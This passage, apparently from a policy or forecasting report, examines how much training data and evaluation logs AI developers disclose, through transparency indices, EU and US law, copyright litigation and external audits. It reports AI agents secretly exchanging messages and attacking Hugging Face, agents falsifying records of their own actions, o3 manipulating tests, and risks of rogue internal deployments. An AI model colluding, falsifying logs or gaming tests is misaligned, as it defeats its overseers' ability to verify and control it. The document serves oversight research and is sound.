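Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores the company on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. OpenAI received one point out of 20 on these, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. It described the training material for its o3 model as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, business partners, users and human trainers, but received no credit for this because it did not state exactly how it had acquired the data. The report lists the main public datasets, the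 amount of data and outside access to it as "Not disclosed".

The index's indicator on outside access is its closest equivalent to an auditor's request for training data. A company earned the point by naming one financially independent organisation with direct access. Two of the 13 companies did so. IBM must have been one of them, because it met all five indicators, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, may have been the other. The remaining 11 could have given an auditor access without announcing it.

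Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits, such as the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, discourage companies from describing their data. But Wan and colleagues also think that company choice matters a great deal, because scores for data and computing in the index ranged from zero to full marks. IBM is an imperfect example for the leading developers to follow, since its model was small and cost about $10 million to build. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, and companies in the index that sell only to businesses were consistently more open than those with consumer products.

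Developers can release a model for anyone to download and still withhold its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable models described as open, none of which came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model, data and training code together. The consortium had built the model on public supercomputers and had no commercial lead to protect.

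### Scores without the means to check them

Companies were much more willing to publish test results than the material needed to repeat the tests. The table shows how many companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed each item.

| Item disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests, at release | 12 |
| Names of outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Amount of training data | 5 |
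| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence that safety measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues point out that good results on ability tests help sell a model, while published risks might help someone sue the company. That would explain the gap between 12 and four. Nobody disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a score came from memorized answers.

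None of the 100 indicators covers evaluation logs. The closest ones cover code and prompts, which would let an outsider rerun the test but not see what happened the first time. A second run can give a different score because models often answer the same question differently, and the company may have changed or withdrawn the model since. IBM, the only company with a repeatable risk test, did not need to disclose any transcripts to earn its point.

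### Nine companies and an empty row

The other project, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers logs directly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on safety twice a year. The 2026 index, published in July, uses 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts awarded the grades from evidence collected up to 3 June.

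One indicator is whether the developer hires independent experts to check its own tests for dangerous abilities. Evidence includes how much of the data and logs the experts could see, whether they could repeat or extend the tests, and whether they published their findings without redaction. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned".

This is the most direct public evidence on access to evaluation logs, but it shows only a lack of disclosure. The institute relied on company documents and a survey, so it would miss a confidential review unless the company mentioned it. The institute's summary states that "almost no company" obtains a truly independent review, a slightly weaker claim than the row of blanks suggests. The institute also credits Anthropic with a commitment to future third-party audits.

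Another indicator covers outside testing before release. Four of the nine companies named their testers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned none, and the index found no details for the other four. Such testing produces the tester's own logs, not the company's. Companies have evidently found it easier to allow outside testing than to publicize a review of their own tests.

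Google and Meta had not named their contracted risk evaluators in the 2025 transparency index, so disclosure of testers' identities may have improved within a year. But the two projects asked different questions, and some of the newer information came from answers to the institute's survey.

The four companies that named testers answered that survey, as did Z.ai. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. No company scored above a C+ overall. Compared with the winter 2025 edition, Meta's grade rose, and those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The grades cover many topics, including whistleblowing rules and military contracts, so they are a weak measure of access to data.

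### Who publishes item-by-item logs

Universities and non-profits publish far more complete evaluation records than developers do. Stanford's HELM project posts the prompts and the models' raw answers as well as average scores. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton, has released logs of more than 21,000 runs in which AI agents attempted tasks such as programming and web browsing. The logs are encrypted to keep the answers out of future training data. SWE-bench, a programming test, has asked entrants to submit step-by-step records with their scores. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, has published scores for individual runs and some of the transcripts.

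With logs like these, an outsider can often recompute a score and look for the kinds of cheating and grading errors described earlier. But the logs may not give an auditor the model's full chain of thought, because testers usually reach commercial models through the public interface. They also mostly cover public tests of ability, not the private tests behind a developer's safety claims.

Among large developers, Meta has come close to full release of evaluation logs for ordinary benchmarks. With its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, it posted the prompts, outputs and scores for individual items in tests of subjects such as mathematics and programming. It did not disclose enough about Llama 4 to earn a point for repeatable tests in the 2025 transparency index. Still, the earlier release suggests that format and cost are not serious obstacles to publishing logs, at least for harmless tests. Developers'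 safety reports often include transcript excerpts, but the developers choose which ones to publish.

### What each law opens, and to whom

Most AI laws require a company to write a new document for the public, such as a summary. A few let a regulator or auditor ask for the underlying records. The table lists the main instruments as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who can see what | Status |
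|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, information requests and evaluations | The European Commission and experts it appoints: documents, further information and the model | Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, training summary | The public: main data sources and broad size ranges | Applies to new models since August 2025, and to older ones from August 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators: the model and supporting information | Voluntary |
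| California SB 53 | The public: safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | The public: a high-level summary of training datasets | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The public: summaries similar to California's | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor: all materials reasonably necessary | Annual audits from January 2028 |
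| Federal FRONTIER Act | An independent auditor | Bill, introduced July 2026 |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers to see records. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers training data, testing and test results. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, which could include evaluation logs. If that is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

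A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether companies resist. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can alert it to a risk or ask it to request information. An ordinary external auditor cannot use either article and has to persuade someone inside that system to act. Experts who gain access must protect trade secrets and other confidential material.

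The public gets a summary of the training content. In the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets, whether they licensed private data, and the most heavily used websites, normally the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. They can report the size of the data as a very broad range. One option for text runs from a billion to 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The summary provides more than OpenAI gave the transparency index, but nobody could use it to check whether a particular test question was in the data.

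The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For models that may pose risks across society, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators assess those risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators may receive the model's internal activity, its chain of thought, a version with the fewest safety measures, relevant training data, test sets and the results of past evaluations.

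This list is generous and includes training data, which evaluators rarely get. But the items are examples of adequate access and information, so a developer could decide that a particular evaluator doesn't need all of them. A developer can also do without external evaluators if its model is as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The more narrowly regulators define "qualified", the easier it is for a developer to claim that it couldn't find any. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and must follow strict security rules.

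The Code also deals with evaluation logs, although the recipient is the EU's AI Office and not an independent auditor. A signatory's report on a model should include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Random selection is a real improvement on excerpts chosen by the company. Five samples could reveal a grader that fails all the time, but probably not one that fails occasionally. If a grading error affects a share e of a large set of items, the chance that at least one of n random samples contains it is

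1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A sample of five items has a 41% chance of including an error that affects 10% of items, and a 10% chance of including one that affects 2%. Sampling would not cause an auditor with every log to miss either error.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

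A developer can therefore comply by reporting that no outsider took part. The medical journals' rule on data sharing statements had the same weakness. But California's law adds a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later ask for that version, an advantage Wolins lacked when psychologists told him they had lost their data.

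AB 2013, a separate California law, covers training data. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. Even a complete summary would not give anyone access to the data. xAI sued in late December 2025, three days before the law took effect, arguing among other things that it would have to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

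New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, also requires developers to summarise the role of third-party evaluators. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither state gives an external auditor a right to see evaluation logs.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first meet the law's definition of a large developer, if that is later. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay for the audit only if payment doesn't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post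 a summary and a redacted copy.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed the law's rules, including those on its own safety framework, which is different from deciding whether a model is safe or recalculating its test scores. If the developer promises certain tests in its framework, an auditor could reasonably ask for the logs to confirm that it ran them. The developer might answer that a signed report of the results is enough, and the phrase "reasonably necessary" leaves room for that argument. The first audits fall in the second year of the forecast period, so the Illinois law can have an effect in 2027 only if companies prepare early.

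### The federal bill and an unpublished framework

Congress is considering a national version. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July 2026, with original cosponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

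According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would give larger developers heavier duties, including risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. It is also meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, so an auditor could lose the access promised in Illinois if the federal terms were weaker.

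OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that expects audits anyway has reasons to prefer one set of rules that also applies to its competitors. Supporting a bill is also easier than handing over logs before the law requires it. OpenAI's endorsement still suggests that it would accept some auditors, because a company that meant to refuse them all would have little reason to back a law requiring audits.

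Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless developers keep records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them. Financial auditors work from entries the company made when the transactions happened. An AI auditor who arrives a year after a test has no comparable record if the developer kept only the scores, and a right of access cannot restore deleted logs.

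The bill's progress has been slow. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to consider it in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). His push followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

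In August 2026 the White House announced a voluntary framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models, but according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it is not releasing the framework to the public. CAISI, the government's testing centre, has also reportedly paused its public reports on models.

Secrecy about the framework prevents outsiders from knowing what the government asks for or how often companies refuse, so a release rate cannot include access under this framework. The secrecy does not mean that developers are withholding logs from the government, and officials may be getting more than any university or non-profit does.

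### Training data in a locked room

Courts have made AI developers open records that no transparency law has. In copyright suits, authors and publishers need to show that a developer copied their work, and American courts can order each side to give the other relevant evidence. OpenAI earned only one of 20 points for disclosing its data, but it has had to let its opponents' lawyers search that data.

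In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it in California agreed that the authors' representatives could inspect training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secure computer with no internet connection. The representatives had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but not copy the data. OpenAI accepted these safeguards for people seeking damages from it, and Charnock and colleagues propose the same kinds of safeguards for auditors.

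When *The New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI, the company gave them virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, to search its training data. The newspapers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the saved work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspapers could not use it to trace where their articles had been used.

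The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI denied destroying evidence and blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. Whoever was right, an auditor who works only on the company's machines can lose weeks of results through an ordinary mistake. Auditors should at least be able to keep a separate copy of their notes and search results.

### Twenty million conversations

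The newspapers also wanted logs of ChatGPT's conversations with users, to see how often it reproduced their articles. These logs record ordinary use, not tests, so they are not evaluation logs, but they are similar in form and much more sensitive. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to users. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

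The two sides then disputed how many logs the newspapers could have. The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that touched on the newspapers' work, saying that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to the case. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing details that could identify users. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused. It then appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

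The judges relied on several protections: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see what remained. They also accepted that conversations without copied articles could be relevant, for example to OpenAI's argument that its use of the articles was fair. Auditors need the whole set for a similar reason, because they cannot calculate how often a model fails if they see only the failures its developer has selected.

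Developers almost never make such a complete release voluntarily, and this one came just over two years after *The New York Times* sued. The newspapers had a legal claim, the money to pursue it and a judge who could punish refusal, none of which a safety auditor normally has. The protective order also prevents the newspapers' experts from freely publishing what they find in the logs.

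## What external auditors of AI developers were allowed to see: the cases of 2025 and 2026

Unlike the newspapers suing OpenAI, safety auditors see only what a developer agrees to show them. Since early 2025, a handful of organisations have reached such agreements and published at least some of the terms. The non-profit METR took part in most of them. In November 2026, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire joined METR in pilots at OpenAI. Apollo Research and Transluce look for deception and similar faults in models, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings.

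The table lists the main cases, with a dash where the terms are not publicly known.

| Auditor and developer | Purpose | Granted | Withheld or limited | Time | Who could redact | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Test new models' abilities | Use of the models | Testing time, for o3 and o4-mini | Short for o3 and o4-mini | Developers approved some reports | Six evaluations |
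| METR with Anthropic, October 2025 | Review a report on sabotage risk | Drafts with and without redactions | – | – | – | A review |
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, early 2026 | Assess risks from agents used inside the companies | Best internal models with raw chains of thought, internal information | – | One-month window | Each company, for its own information | One joint report |
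| METR and Redwood Research with OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Answer seven questions about the Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 agent messages and files, talks with nine researchers | The main model, direct access to systems, events outside agreed dates | Six days | OpenAI | A report |
| METR with Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Measure how much AI speeds up AI research | Training metrics, internal test scores, a private risk report, about 15 interviews | Unrestricted access to systems | 11 weeks | Anthropic | An assessment without most of the key evidence, and a review |
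| Apollo Research with OpenAI, from November 2026 | Look for models working against their developer | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records | Free contact with employees | Four months | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports planned |
| Transluce with OpenAI, from December 2026 | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts | Whatever OpenAI declines on request | Six weeks | OpenAI | A report planned, on released models only |
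| METR with OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | Samples of model versions, logs and monitoring records | Other training runs | – | – | – |
| Goodfire with OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Study models' internal workings during training | – | – | – | – | Some findings planned |

### Testing before release

METR published nine evaluations of AI models in 2025. According to METR's list, the developer took part in six, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

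In these evaluations, the developer mainly supplied a model to test. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers, including METR and Apollo Research, had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI said that outside teams used their own methods to test behaviors and abilities including deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. The logs of such tests belong to the testers rather than the company.

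METR also had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the models, so its scores were closer to a minimum than to a measure of their abilities. It also found that o3 had manipulated tests in its own favour. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety. METR said that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage the risk.

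Anthropic tried a different arrangement in autumn 2025 for a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR could therefore see what the public version left out, which it could not have learned by questioning the model.

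The same approach worked less well with Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Its section on automated research relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own test suites and a survey of how staff used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. In May, METR (2026) published its judgment that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that the staff survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

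Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much more access. An auditor can therefore publish a critical verdict and keep its relationship with a developer, at least when the developer has already committed to outside review.

### Four developers and a silent exit

From February 2026, METR ran a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. Each also gave METR unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.

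METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. None of the four companies could veto the public report, though they received a draft a week before publication. This gave METR a good deal more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required a developer's approval to publish certain evaluations.

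Other terms favoured the companies. A company could leave the exercise, without public mention, at any time before it approved the use of its information. Since the private report came first, a company could apparently read METR's findings and then withdraw. METR also noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Under this rule, it removed several interesting details without telling readers where.

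METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers, and that this affected both the exit clause and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main finding. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader commented under the summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." A psychologist asking a colleague for data is in roughly the same position, but METR will need the cooperation of the same four companies again next year.

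### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest release of logs followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI gave three investigators access to the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They accepted no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms and methods.

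The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded similar behaviour during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards, and its plans for preventing another attack. The agreement therefore gave the investigators no scope to judge how well OpenAI had handled the agents' behaviour.

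OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their draft reports, the investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. For the last visit, in mid-August, it ran a broader search and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought.

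That took 17 days, compared with nearly 40 months for the Tamiflu reports. OpenAI had strong reasons to act quickly, because the attack had alarmed the public and the company was still trying to understand it. An auditor who asks for the logs of a routine test, when there has been no scandal, may not get them as quickly.

OpenAI did not let the investigators query the main model involved, and said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing it too. The investigators also could not search the company's systems, so they had to ask for each dataset. They talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

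This is the closest any completed case has come to releasing evaluation logs in full. It still differs from the requests in the forecasting question because the transcripts concerned an incident, not a published safety claim, and lacked times for individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct.

### Records that the agents had falsified

To check whether any transcripts were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from those the agents had exchanged and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the set contained a bit over 90% of the agents' messaging activity. The investigators could check for gaps deliberately because the messages were a second record, whereas researchers had found the gap in Facebook's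 dataset only by luck.

Even a complete set of transcripts could be inaccurate, because agents sometimes falsified part of the record of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts and expected the true share to be somewhat higher, because its searches had missed some cases. The cases it found were small tests and easy to recognise. It saw no sign of falsification on a larger scale but could not rule it out.

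Some of the transcripts that OpenAI gave investigators were false because the models being tested had altered them. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no evidence that it had. Earlier requests for scientific data offer no precedent for this, since false raw data from a scientist usually means that a person made a mistake or committed fraud. Even when a developer cooperates honestly, an auditor therefore needs to compare a transcript with some other record that the model could not reach.

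Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not catch them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

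OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

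The auditors also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident. This worry affected their judgement about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right to the logs would not have had to weigh that risk.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its longest investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR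 called this access unprecedented.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR's list consists of scores, metrics, analyses and interviews, and does not mention the item-by-item logs behind the scores.

The main dispute was over publication. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

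As a result, readers can follow only part of the argument. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis put the increase in speed at 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's confidence that the figure is near two therefore rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. METR said this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

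Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is believable, since a record of which training methods worked would be valuable to any competitor. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decided what to redact, and METR reported the reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

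METR was able to disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. It had also received the private version of the company's August risk report. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Its private estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

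METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact the evidence for this finding, but not the finding itself. The public statement was not false, but only someone who had read both the redacted and unredacted versions could have seen how close it came to being false.

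### Employee-like access, promised and delivered

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, and warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack the necessary access, resources or influence. Companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

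Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. By then the 11-week investigation was nearly over, so it mostly reflects the earlier terms of access. The six-person team had company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

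Anthropic also named SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and Accenture, a large consulting firm, as evaluators. It was in early talks with Hugging Face as well. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR can easily meet this standard because it takes no payment. Accenture gets its revenue from corporate clients, so outsiders will need to know who pays it for the evaluations and what other business it does with Anthropic.

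Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says assessors may receive model versions, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on what each assessment needs. This is much more than the company discloses publicly.

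Of the assignments whose length is known, Apollo Research's is the largest. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the means by which OpenAI controls them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to OpenAI, the first stage includes relevant training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged. If OpenAI provides this material, Apollo Research will be one of the few outside safety evaluators to have seen training data, though the two organisations have to agree on what is relevant.

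OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition, that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

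METR's pilot begins with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards. METR can sample model versions, logs from training and testing, and the monitors' records, and it sets its own priorities within that run. In November, there was only preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring itself.

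Goodfire's pilot looks less like an audit. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of the findings and will use them to fix problems, though Goodfire also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz likens this to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but an auditor that a developer has tried to buy is awkwardly placed to criticise it.

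Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

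OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that they have a way to obtain statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but judged that they did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without permission.

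### Transluce's terms

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December 2026, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. The pilot comes close to the kind of audit in the forecasting question because it will assess the quality of the developer's own tests.

The staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also examine selected alignment tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and OpenAI's documents arguing that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

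The published terms let Transluce see "selected" tests but do not explain who selects them or how. If OpenAI selects them, a favourable result could be due to which tests it chose. Selecting tests at random, or letting Transluce choose from a full list, would solve most of this problem, much as random samples do under the EU's Code of Practice.

Transluce may ask for more as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. No other agreement described here includes such a record. Outsiders could use it to calculate a release rate if Transluce describes the requests precisely enough to count and reports partial approvals as partial.

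OpenAI pays Transluce nothing but covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval beforehand, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a known critic. The published terms do not mention any duty to disclose a rejection.

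Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. Even if the public version omits important evidence, someone other than the managers under review will have read it.

Transluce controls the text of its public report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It may not publish any results about models used only inside OpenAI, so the public wouldn't learn of even a very worrying discovery about one of them, though the committee would.

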